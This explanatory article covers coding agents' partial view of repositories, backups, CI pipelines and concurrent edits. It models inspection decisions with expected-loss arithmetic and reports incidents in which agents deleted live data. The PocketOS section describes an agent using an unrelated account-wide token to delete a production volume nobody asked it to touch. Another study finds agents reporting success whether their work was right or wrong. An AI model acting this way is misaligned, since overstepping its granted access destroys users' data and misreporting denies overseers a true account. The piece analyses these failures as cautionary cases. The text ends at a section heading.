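# Limited context in coding agents: backups, CI pipelines and concurrent human edits

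## What a coding agent sees of a system, and what it misses

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop. It reads and edits files, runs commands, and chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used examples. People give these agents jobs they would otherwise give to a programmer, such as fixing a bug, upgrading a library or tidying up a repository.

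A coding agent reads only part of a system but can also act on the parts it hasn't read. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude can do anything that the user could do from the command line. One command can delete a directory whose files the agent never opened, or start a deployment through a configuration file it never read. Reading only part of the system usually does no harm, because most of a repository is irrelevant to most tasks. It does harm when the unread part contains the only copy of something, or a colleague's half-finished edit.

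### One session, step by step

The program around the model is the harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the software layer that turns a stateless model into a working agent by giving it tools, memory, permission limits and an execution loop. A stateless model remembers nothing between requests, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time. At any moment, the model has only that text and its general knowledge from training to work with.

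*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex puts ahead of the user's first message: general instructions, tool definitions, a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and network addresses a command may touch), any instructions from the user's configuration and the project, and a short note with the working directory and type of shell. The list doesn't include Git status, so a model in Codex, as Bolin describes it, starts without knowing whether the repository contains uncommitted changes (edits not yet recorded in Git, the version-control program), but it can find out by running `git status`. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, Claude Code also sends the operating system, notes that Claude saved in earlier sessions, and a block with the Git branch, status and recent commits.

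That block is a snapshot, and Claude Code does not refresh it. *Chapter 14 Context Construction and System Prompt*, part of an unofficial guide to Claude Code's source, quotes the label telling the model that the status "will not update during the conversation". The same chapter gives a limit of 2,000 characters for the status text, beyond which the model has to run the command itself. The snapshot is left unchanged to save money. Text that exactly matches the beginning of an earlier request costs roughly a tenth of the normal price, and a Git status that changed with every edit would break the match for everything after it. *atomcode-core 4.23.1*, an open-source terminal agent, adopts the same solution, and its source comments explain this trade-off and attribute the same reasoning to Claude Code. An agent that started at nine still has the nine o'clock status in its context at noon. It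 can run the command again at any time, but the new output is added to the end of the conversation and the old status remains.

Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which people tell agents about a project, go out of date in the same way. Claude Code reads the project's main CLAUDE.md once, and an edit takes effect only when the user restarts or clears the session, or when the harness condenses the conversation. Codex also reads its files once per run, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. It walks from the root of the repository down to the directory where the user started it, and stops adding files when their total size reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default. If the user starts Codex at the root, it will not load the AGENTS.md in `services/payments/`, even if the task involves that directory. The model can still open that file if it has a reason to.

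The loop then begins with the user's message. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing a directory. The harness runs the call, appends the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. From then on, the model learns about the system only from tool output and messages added by the user or the harness. If the agent has not opened a file, the file's contents are absent from the conversation, though its name may have appeared in a directory listing.

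Tool output has gaps of its own. Anthropic's *Tools reference* gives the limits for Claude Code:

- When a command succeeds, the model gets up to about 30,000 characters of output. Anything longer goes into a file, and the model receives the path and a short preview.
- When a command fails, the model gets about 10,000 characters, cut from the beginning and the end, and no file.
- A search by file name returns at most 100 files.
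- A search by content skips every file that the project has told Git to ignore. The search by file name does find those.

The harness marks most of these cuts, so an attentive agent can ask for the rest. Anthropic describes no such mark for the ignored files. An empty result from a content search may mean that the word occurs nowhere, or only in a directory the search skipped.

### Compaction

A long session eventually fills the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. The harness then replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. Codex does this automatically once the conversation passes a set length. Part of the replacement is encrypted, so the user cannot read that part to check what has survived. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes a model trained to work across several context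 windows in this way, over millions of tokens (word fragments) in a single task.

According to Anthropic, when Claude Code summarizes a conversation, it keeps the user's requests, the files it examined or changed with important snippets, errors and their fixes, and the remaining work. It drops full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. It rereads the main CLAUDE.md from disk, but does not reload a subdirectory's CLAUDE.md until it next reads a file in that subdirectory. Detailed instructions from early in the conversation may also be lost, so Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md.

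The Git snapshot taken at startup is in the system prompt, the block of instructions ahead of the conversation, which compaction leaves unchanged. Compaction would therefore keep the startup status word for word but summarize or drop the output of every later `git status`.

*Control Under Compression* (2026) reports on CompressAgent, a study of what happens when an agent's system instructions, tool descriptions and policy rules are compressed. When that text was compressed badly, agents silently dropped safety policies, and some failed to call tools at all. Ordinary compaction in Claude Code leaves the system prompt intact, so the finding does not apply directly. But a rule that the user typed into the chat ("don't touch the database folder") is part of the conversation, which compaction does compress.

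An agent also loses information when it delegates. It can hand research to a subagent, a second instance with its own context window, but it gets back only the final report and never sees what the subagent left out. In the session Anthropic uses as an illustration, the subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420.

### What Git can bring back

A mistake matters less if somebody can undo it, and most software projects use Git for that. Willison's *Using Git with coding agents* defines a repository as a folder on disk that can track changes to the files in it. Work starts in the working files, the ordinary files that an editor or an agent changes. It then passes to the staging area, which holds the versions that the next commit will include. A commit is a permanent, dated record of a set of changes, with a message and an author. A remote is a copy of the repository on another machine,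 often on the hosting service GitHub, and pushing means sending commits there.

Work in Git becomes safer as it moves from the working files to the staging area, then to a local commit, and finally to a remote repository. Pushed commits exist on a second machine, so losing the laptop does not lose them. Local commits are nearly as safe. Even after a command removes them from their branch, they can be recovered for about 30 days by default through the reflog, Git's log of where the branch used to point. Changes that were only staged are less certain to survive. Git stored their contents at that point, and `git fsck` can often find them, but without the file names. Changes that exist only in the working files usually cannot be recovered. Adam Johnson warns in *Git: avoid reset --hard, use reset --keep instead* that `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes and that Git offers no way to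 recover them.

Git cannot restore work it never recorded. Willison writes that "everything in git can always be undone", and so there is little risk in trying things. He is discussing merges, and the claim is about right for them, but it does not hold for unrecorded work. His advice on finding lost code covers only code that somebody had committed or stashed (put aside in Git's temporary store).

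Untracked and ignored files are most at risk because no commit contains an older version of them. An untracked file is one that nobody has added to Git. An ignored file is an untracked file that matches a pattern in the project's `.gitignore`, so Git also leaves it out of its normal listings. People ignore files because they contain passwords, are very large, or can be rebuilt in a minute. Git doesn't record which reason applies, so it treats an ignored folder of build output the same way as an ignored folder containing the customer database.

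Untracked and ignored files are also easy to delete. `git reset --hard` mostly leaves untracked files alone, but `git clean -fd` removes them, and `git clean -xfd` removes ignored files as well. OpenAI lists this last command among the operations that a harmless-sounding request like "clean the folder" can hide. Deleting the whole project folder also deletes Git's local history, which is stored in a hidden directory inside it, so only what someone had pushed or copied elsewhere remains.

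Harnesses have their own undo function. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before Claude edits it, which helps with uncommitted work that Git could not restore. Anthropic notes that these copies cannot reverse what an agent has done to a database or a deployment.

### Backups, pipelines and worktrees

A backup is a copy of data that people keep so they can restore the data if they lose the original. A copy is a backup because of how people use it, and nothing in the file itself has to show this. An ordinary copy becomes the only backup if the others fail.

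A continuous integration (CI) pipeline is a set of automated jobs that build, test or deploy software when an event such as a push occurs. Its instructions are usually in a small text file, called the workflow, in the repository. The jobs run on other machines.

A worktree is a second set of working files attached to the same Git repository. People and agents can each work in their own worktree to avoid editing the same copy. A new worktree contains only the tracked files, without the original's ignored directories or anyone's uncommitted changes. An agent that starts in one is less likely to damage that missing work, but also less likely to notice that it exists.

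### An invented example: the web shop

The following case is made up. It will serve as a common example from here on.

A small company keeps the repository for its web shop on a shared development server, where a coding agent runs. The repository has a directory called `dump_old/`, which `.gitignore` excludes from Git. Despite its name, it holds the newest dump (a complete export to a file) of the shop's database, because somebody redirected the nightly export there months ago as a stopgap. A cloud storage account is supposed to receive a weekly copy, but the agent has no password for it. The repository also contains a workflow that deploys the shop to its customers on every push to the `main` branch. The team has agreed not to release anything before a sale ends on Friday, but nobody has written this down in the repository. A colleague is editing `billing.py` in the same working directory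 as the agent. She has saved some of her changes and has others unsaved in her editor, but she has committed none of them.

The user asks the agent to "clean up the repo and fix the invoice bug".

The request is ordinary, and a programmer in their first week might run into the same problems. But the agent is ignorant in several different ways here.

| Kind of gap | In the web shop | What the agent can do about it |
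|---|---|---|
| It could read this, but has not | The dates of the files in `dump_old/`; the workflow that deploys on a push | Look |
| It cannot reach this | Whether the cloud account really holds a copy of the dump | Nothing, without access |
| This has changed since it looked | The colleague saves `billing.py` again after the agent has read it | Look again, just before writing |
| Only people know this | The agreement not to release before Friday; why the newest dump is in a directory with "old" in its name | Ask, if there is someone to ask |
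| It read this and then lost it | A listing showed that the dump dated from last night, and the summary after compaction left the date out | Look again, if anything prompts it to |

The most important distinction is between what the agent has not looked up and what it cannot look up. The agent can check the dates in `dump_old/` with one command, so if it deletes the directory without checking them, better habits of inspection would help. But it cannot find out from the development server whether last week's copy reached the cloud account. A safeguard that doesn't depend on knowing this can still help, such as a rule that the agent may not delete ignored files at all.

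What an agent can see also depends on its settings. By default, OpenAI's Codex runs local sessions without network access, so it can't see what colleagues have pushed since the last download. If the user allows network access, the agent can retrieve those changes with `git fetch`. Access to the deployment service's logs or a password to the cloud account likewise extends what an agent can see. Two agents with the same model and repository can therefore differ in what they can find out, and anyone judging an agent's mistake has to know what access it had.

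An agent can also ask people for information, though this is unreliable. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions. By default a question stays open until the user answers, but users can set a time limit of one, five or ten minutes, after which Claude proceeds on its own judgment. In an unattended run, there may be no one to ask. The person who gave the task may also not know the answer, for example if they asked for the repository to be tidied but someone else redirected the nightly export.

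An agent can see some changes to a file and miss others. When a file that Claude has read changes on disk, Claude Code adds a note to the conversation, and Claude can read the file again. For other things, such as a running CI job or a directory, the agent has to repeat its check or set up a watch. The agent can find the colleague's saved changes to `billing.py` by running `git status` or reading the file, but neither will show her unsaved changes, which are still only in her editor.

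## Why a sensible action can be wrong when part of the system is hidden

Suppose a second web shop has a repository with exactly the same directory listing as the one in the example, but its ignored directory `dump_old/` holds a two-year-old export that nobody wants. Deleting the directory is right in the second shop but may be a disaster in the first. An agent that has read only the listing sees the same text in both shops, so it has no basis for treating them differently. A language model's output is partly random, so the agent might delete the directory in one run and keep it in the next, but the odds would be the same in both shops.

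More thought does not change this. Reasoning is useful for recognizing that the agent cannot tell the shops apart and for finding a command that would distinguish them, but the agent still has to run that command.

### A decision with a hidden state

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, start from a robot in an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. A robot that reacts only to what it sees at the moment will do the same thing in every place that looks the same, which they call "hardly a promising approach". They use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent never sees the state of the world directly. The agent gets observations that depend on the state, and it updates a probability for each possible state after every action and observation. Ge, Ruan and colleagues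 (2026), in *ANTE*, describe a coding agent in the same terms, with the repository as part of the hidden state.

A single decision needs only a small version of this. Let s be the true state of the system, o everything the agent has observed, a an action, and L(a, s) the loss if the agent takes action a in state s. The best action is the one with the lowest expected loss:

expected loss of a = sum over all s of P(s | o) × L(a, s)

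If two states would produce the observation o equally often, then o leaves their relative probability exactly where it was before the agent looked.

The model treats looking as an action like any other, with drawbacks and benefits. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward of 10. Opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. Opening a door at random has an expected value of −45, so an agent with no idea where the tiger is should listen. If the game goes on indefinitely, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Listening again helps because each attempt is a new chance to hear correctly, but listing an unchanged directory again gives the same output, so an agent working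 in a repository needs a different kind of check.

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) had already shown how to value such checks. The value of information is how much it lowers the expected loss of the best available decision. This value therefore depends on both the stakes and the uncertainty, and it is zero if the information could not change the decision.

### The directory in minutes of work

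The following numbers are invented. The agent puts the chance that `dump_old/` holds the only copy of the database at 2%. Losing that copy would create 10,000 minutes of work, about a month for one person. If the agent leaves the directory in place, somebody has to spend 60 minutes dealing with it later. Inspecting it (reading the file dates, searching for scripts that write there) takes 1 minute and detects the danger 90% of the time. Asking an owner who knows the answer takes 15 minutes. If the agent learns of a danger, it leaves the directory alone, and somebody spends the 60 minutes later.

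| Option | Calculation | Expected loss in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0.02 × 10,000 | 200 |
| Leave it in place | 60 | 60 |
| Inspect, then delete if nothing turns up | 1 + 0.018 × 60 + 0.002 × 10,000 | about 22 |
| Ask, then delete if the owner agrees | 15 + 0.02 × 60 | about 16 |

Deleting the directory immediately is the worst option, even though it does no harm 98 times out of 100. Without further information, the agent's best choice is to leave the directory alone, with an expected loss of 60 minutes. Inspecting it first reduces the expected loss to 21 minutes, not counting the minute the inspection takes, so the inspection is worth 39 minutes in Howard's sense.

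Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the 0.2% of cases in which the directory is the only copy and the inspection misses it. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance that the directory is the only copy drops from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 490, which is still high enough to justify a 15-minute question.

The choice between inspecting and asking depends on the numbers. Inspecting loses less time on average if a question takes more than about 21 minutes, or if the chance of danger is below about 1.4%. Asking also works only if somebody knows the answer. If inspection caught the danger less than about 71% of the time, the agent would do better to leave the directory alone. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. One for every ten safe directories would add about 6 minutes to the average time lost by inspecting.

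The case for looking before deleting hardly depends on the 2%. If p is the chance of danger, deleting at once has an expected loss of 10,000p minutes. Inspecting first has an expected loss of 1 + 0.9p × 60 + 0.1p × 10,000, or 1 + 1,054p minutes. The two are equal when 8,946p = 1, so a one-minute inspection is better unless p is below about 1 in 9,000, which means the agent is about 99.99% sure that the directory is expendable.

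On these numbers, an agent that inspects, finds nothing and then deletes makes a better decision than one that deletes without checking, but it will still destroy the only copy in about 1 in 500 such cases. The agent that doesn't check will usually do no harm. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent decided.

### How quickly a read goes stale

`dump_old/` stays much the same while the agent makes up its mind, but `billing.py` may not, because a colleague is editing it. If her saves arrive at random at a constant average rate, the chance that she has saved since the agent last read the file is:

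chance that the read is stale = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

At half an edit an hour, a 20-minute-old read of a file is stale about 15% of the time. A Git status from nine o'clock has a 78% chance of being out of date for that file by noon. Reading the file again ten seconds before writing to it reduces the chance to about 0.14%.

People do not save at a constant rate. A colleague in the middle of a change may save every few minutes and then go to lunch, so her average rate understates the risk while she is editing.

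Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested what happens when a value changes after an agent has read it. Their agents operated office software rather than repositories. In one task the agent had to book a clinic appointment, and the application moved the session to another location after showing the original one. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 attempts when the confirmation step showed nothing extra. It succeeded in 2 of 16 when given a reminder to check and a link to the source page, and in 15 of 16 when the confirmation step showed the new location. In principle, the agent could have found the change in every attempt, because the source page was available throughout.

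The same model did much better on insurance claims, where the reimbursement limit changed in the same way. It rechecked the policy without a reminder and got all 10 claims right. Whether an agent rechecks evidently depends on the task and the interface, so an agent that does so in one setting may not in another.

### Why an agent's estimates may be poor

The arithmetic in these examples is easy for a current model, but estimating the 2% correctly is harder. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, a puzzle with three boxes, one of which held a prize. Each box the model checked reduced the prize's value. The model matched the optimal policy in 94% of cases when they told it the probability for each box, and in 23% when they did not. The 94% shows that even a small model can weigh the benefit of a check against its drawbacks. The 23% does not prove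 bad reasoning, because a model can hardly match a policy based on odds it does not know.

In another of the paper's tasks, the model could have learned the odds from experience, because file names gave hints about file formats. But reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) left it with a fixed habit of testing before running any code, however much effort a test took. For `dump_old/`, a fixed habit of looking first would be close to ideal, because looking takes so little effort. But the model had learned to test file formats, and nothing in that task would teach it to check who else relies on a directory.

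An agent also sees the consequences of some mistakes but not others. If it deletes a module that the shop's code needs, the next test run fails within seconds, but if it deletes `dump_old/`, the command finishes without an error and every test still passes. Nobody notices the loss until somebody tries to restore the database, perhaps months after the session ended.

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested a coding agent in a fictional company built in Odoo, a program that businesses use for sales, stock, purchasing and staff records. The agent had a command line, a task and a list of company policies. They ran it with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty, and a separate checker compared the final database with the correct one. Wrong field names and malformed requests raised errors that the agent could see and fix,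 but no error appeared when it broke a policy or chose an expensive plan where a cheaper one would do. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong.

In one run the agent had to scrap circuit boards with water damage. It assumed they were stored in a fridge, searched the stock records for one, found nothing and concluded that somebody had already discarded the boards. The boards were in the warehouse with all the others. The search ran without an error, so the agent got no signal that its assumption was wrong.

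Ivanov and colleagues suspect that training on code teaches agents to assume a task is done once the code runs. They did not test this, and the two models they used are now more than a year old. A newer model might question its assumptions more often, but it would still get no error messages.

Agents can be overconfident even about the tasks themselves. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared coding agents' estimates of their chances of finishing a task with their results. The agents succeeded in 22% to 35% of cases, depending on the model, and all of them systematically overestimated their chances. Agents have even less feedback to learn from about damage they cause elsewhere.

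Training may make this worse. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service on which Amazon trains coding agents, which created 3.1 million sandboxes (temporary, isolated environments) in two weeks. In each task, the agent works on a copy of a repository. When it stops, the training program extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch in a separate sandbox, runs tests there to set the reward, and then releases both sandboxes. A Git patch would not normally record the deletion of an ignored directory, so an agent could delete one without losing reward unless it needed the contents itself. Tests also cover only "a thin layer of intent", as *The Verification Horizon* (2026) puts it.

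Temporary environments like these are common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a fresh container for each attempt, destroyed at the end. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes agents in these environments as "notorious for deleting critical binaries" and even removing the file system, so DeepSeek restricted what a sandbox allows. In most training environments for coding, nobody else is working either. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* that the world in such training changes only after the agent acts.

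This kind of training may make agents underrate backups and other people's edits, but this is a hypothesis. The best support for it is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered the user's edits. It then added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during training, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. OpenAI does not attribute the original behavior to a lack of other writers in training, but its remedy fits that explanation.

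As another remedy, Ge and colleagues train an agent to predict the result of each action before taking it, and then compare the prediction with what happens. The agent's accuracy rose from 44% to 69% during training. But the scored predictions cover only whether a check passes and whether a command exits cleanly. The command that deletes the shop's only backup exits cleanly, so this training would not penalize an agent for failing to foresee the loss.

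### Dangers the agent never considers

Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent has a complete and correct model of how the world works, but a coding agent does not have one. If the agent never considers that a directory with "old" in its name might hold the newest dump, it assigns that possibility zero probability. It then calculates that deleting the directory has an expected loss of zero and that a minute of inspection would be wasted, so it deletes without looking, which is the most dangerous option. New evidence can't correct this until the agent adds the possibility to its list, because updating multiplies the old probability by a factor, and zero times anything is zero.

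*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent asked to clean up a small directory deletes `.env.old`, the only copy of the production credentials. The file's name makes it look like a leftover, so an agent that relies on the name sees no risk in deleting it.

A partial answer is for the agent to reserve some probability for "something depends on this that I haven't thought of". Even a tiny reserve can justify looking before deleting. An agent that doesn't know what it is looking for will miss more, but if a one-minute look caught only one in ten of these unnamed dangers, and the losses were the same as before, looking would still be better than deleting at once whenever the chance of such a danger was above about 1 in 1,000. The size of the reserve can be set by judgment or from records of what has gone wrong in similar repositories. If it is too large, the agent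 will ask about every temporary file.

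## Deleting what turns out to be a backup or someone's only copy

When the user asks the agent in the web shop to "clean up the repo", `dump_old/` is an obvious candidate for deletion. The agent can be wrong about what the directory is and about what will remain once it is deleted. Well-known accidents from 2025 and 2026 include both mistakes, and in most of them one command or one question would have revealed the problem in time.

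### Names and ignored files

A name such as `old` or `tmp` shows what somebody thought of a file when they named it, and it can stay the same after the file's use changes, as it did in the web shop. Dates, sizes and references are better evidence. The newest file in `dump_old/` dates from last night, and a search for the directory's name would find the export script if the script is in the repository. If the export runs from the server's own scheduler, that search finds nothing, and only the date suggests that the directory is still in use.

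An agent can also delete the dump without considering its name, by running `git clean -xfd`, which removes ignored files too. If the agent assumes ignored files are build output, this looks like a thorough cleanup. Previewing the deletion with `git clean -xfdn` is of limited help, because a directory that Git ignores as a whole appears as a single line, "Would remove dump_old/", which repeats the misleading name without listing the contents.

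Automatic checks on dangerous commands may miss this case too. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) gives examples of what Codex has blocked since version 0.144.5. The only `git clean` example targets a location outside the workspace, but the shop's dump is inside it.

### Paths that lead somewhere else

A deletion command acts on whatever its path leads to when it runs. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another path, and Windows junctions work similarly for directories. A mount makes another disk or a network drive appear as an ordinary directory. On Linux, `rm -r` deletes a symbolic link without following it, but enters mounted directories unless the user adds an option to prevent this. A deletion script written by an agent may follow links as well as enter mounts.

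One such script deleted 48,218 live files. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, a developer had told Claude Code to copy files from a stock-options analysis project, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test copy of the project, called the "mirror", which contained 614 junctions leading back to the live files. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* adds that the project's own script could not refresh the mirror in place, so Claude wrote a cleanup script. The cleanup script protected junctions at the top level but followed those nested deeper. It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

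The live files included Git's store of past versions. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but it could not restore their contents. The developer had not been pushing to a remote. Both articles rely on a single Reddit post that is no longer online. If the post is accurate, the agent had identified junctions as a danger, since it wrote a safeguard against them. It could have listed all 614 before deleting anything.

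The symbol `~` and the variable `$HOME` create a similar trap. Both stand for the user's home directory, and the shell replaces them with the full path before the command starts. Willison (2025) quotes a case in which Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, and the last item wiped the user's home directory. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes a case in which Claude Code had earlier created a directory literally named `~` by mistake. When it tried to remove that directory with `rm -rf ~`, without quotation marks, the shell substituted the real home directory.

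An agent may also write the correct path and still delete the wrong files, because the path can be lost before the command runs. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a Codex user reports that an agent tried to delete a small temporary folder by passing the command through two shells in turn. The user's best explanation is that the folder's name was lost between the two, so the command applied to the whole workspace.

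### GPT-5.6 and the home directory

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and within days users reported deleted files. The investor Matt Shumer wrote that Sol, the largest model in the family, had deleted almost all the files on a Mac. The AI Incident Database records his post and a similar one by Bruno Lemos.

On July 16, Willison (2026) quoted an explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions most commonly happened when the user ran Codex in full-access mode without the sandbox or auto review, a check that rejects high-risk actions. In these cases, the model tried to point `$HOME` to a temporary directory and deleted the real `$HOME` by mistake.

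Sottiaux's statement does not include the commands, but two lines are enough to show how the mistake can arise:

```
HOME=/tmp/test some-program
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line sets the new value only for `some-program`, so `$HOME` is still the user's home directory in the second line. An agent that believes it has changed the variable for the whole session will think the second line deletes a temporary directory. Printing `$HOME` before the deletion would have shown its real value.

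Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux as saying that such incidents happen "extremely rarely" and that a detailed post-mortem would follow. Accounts of that follow-up are second-hand. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists an instruction to Codex not to reuse system variables, stricter automatic checks on deletions, and more safety training. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), summarizing a report by The Decoder, adds that OpenAI closed a route that could put users in full-access mode unintentionally, so some of the people who lost files may not have chosen to run without protection.

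Sottiaux's three conditions don't cover every report. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a Mac user says the Documents folder emptied on September 22, 2026, the day Codex was first used on that machine. Full access was off, and the session log contained no command that deleted or moved the folder. The cause is unknown and may have nothing to do with the model.

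The developer Sebastien Guillemot lost his home directory when Claude tested a deletion safeguard, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Guillemot had asked Claude for a script that would give each agent its own folder under `/tmp` and delete it afterwards. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete `/tmp` itself or the home directory, and the script correctly classed both as dangerous. The test's cleanup step then deleted the home directory because it used a variable with the same name as the one that held the forbidden path. Guillemot stopped the process too late, but recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other traces.

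Before the accident, Anthropic's harness had flagged the work as risky and switched from Claude Fable to the older Opus 4.8. Tom's Hardware suggests that the stronger model might have noticed the name clash, but nobody has tested that.

A configuration file, like a variable, can point to the wrong place. Prisma, which makes database tools, cites a case where a request to add one field to a database ended with 87 tables dropped. The project's `.env` file, which held the database's address, pointed to the live system. An agent that reads only the code can't tell whose data the database holds.

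### PocketOS: backups on the disk they protect

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database at Railway, a hosting company, on a volume (a disk provided as a service). On Friday, April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, deleted that volume.

The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of the system where the company tests changes. It found login details that did not match and decided to solve the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do. This required an API token, a kind of password that lets a program send commands to Railway. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent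 a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID. The whole thing took nine seconds, and Railway's interface required no confirmation.

Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the request deleted them too. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, car-rental companies had no record of who the customers at their counters were, and Crane spent the day helping reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

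Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, did not know it could also delete volumes, and writes that every Railway token has unlimited rights. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token covered the whole account, the broadest scope available, but that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or a single project and environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

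A narrower token existed, and one limited to staging should have stopped the deletion. But these tokens restrict where a program may act, and Abdelwahab mentions limits on what it may do only for a separate login system for third-party apps. Crane's complaint that a token made for domains should not be able to delete a disk is still reasonable.

Within days, Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored the deleted data, apparently in full, and Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has everything back. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data center, even for customers who haven't set up backups. The agent's request had also marked the customer's backups as deleted, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard.

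This rescue might not work for tables deleted inside a running database. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had made that mistake asked Railway for the same help. The customer was told that the two situations were very different. PocketOS had lost a whole volume, and Railway held a snapshot for such cases.

The agent had a token for the whole account, so it could presumably have asked Railway which services and environments used the volume. It could also have read the documentation on volumes, which warned that wiping one deletes all its backups. Railway's description of the command warned that it "will permanently delete the volume and all its data", as an employee reminded another customer in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread about a deletion on April 13. But nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent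 could have seen the copies at the other site, and Crane didn't know about them either. Only Crane knew what the token was for, unless the file explained it.

Lack of information only partly explains this deletion, though better information might have prevented it. The agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task to do something nobody had asked for. Its instructions also prohibited destructive Git commands without an explicit request. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, so the rule did not literally cover it, but the deletion clearly went against the rule's purpose.

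### DataTalks.Club: a state file that changed underneath the command

Terraform creates servers, databases and networks from a written description, and records in a state file which real resources belong to that description. `terraform plan` compares the description with the state file and lists what it would change, `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed in the state file. Terraform doesn't search the cloud account for resources missing from the file. If the file itself is missing, Terraform plans to build the system again, even if it is already running.

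Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes an incident on February 26, 2026. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses, and was using Claude Code to set up a second website on AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev planned to have the new site share the course platform's Terraform setup. Claude advised against this, but Grigorev overruled it.

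The Terraform state file was still on Grigorev's old laptop, so on the new one Terraform planned to create everything from scratch. The plan included about a hundred resources when it should have had five or six, according to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with Grigorev. Claude Code was running without permission prompts and had already started to apply the plan. Grigorev stopped the process, but by then it had created some duplicates alongside the real system.

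Claude began deleting the duplicates one by one with Amazon's command-line tool. In the interview, Grigorev recalls telling it not to touch production and to show a list first. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the old Terraform folder and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing.

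Until then, the state file in that folder had listed only the duplicates, and `terraform destroy` would have removed only those. Afterwards it listed the course platform. Claude found some resources hard to delete individually and proposed `terraform destroy` as the cleaner method, since Terraform had created them. Grigorev thought this sensible and let the command run. It deleted the database, the network, the server cluster and the load balancers. The last command was destructive because the complete state file had been restored; the missing file had led only to duplicates. Fortune (2026) attributes the accident to the setup mistake on a new laptop that began it.

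This is a stale read because the agent believed the state file covered only duplicates, which had been true a short time before, until the agent's own action made it false. `terraform state list` would have listed the production database by name, and `terraform plan -destroy` would have previewed its deletion. Grigorev doesn't mention either command. In the post's timeline, Grigorev blames an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation Terraform normally requires.

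Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a backup every night at two. But the console showed no backups. AWS had deleted the automated snapshots along with the database, as the request specified. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to the monthly bill, and the support staff found a snapshot hidden from customers, which neither Grigorev nor the agent could have seen. They restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows, part of two and a half years of student work. Grigorev teaches Terraform and had not known that the backups would disappear too, so it would be odd to expect the agent to have raised the point unprompted, though it could have looked it up.

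### Three virtual machines in place of three others

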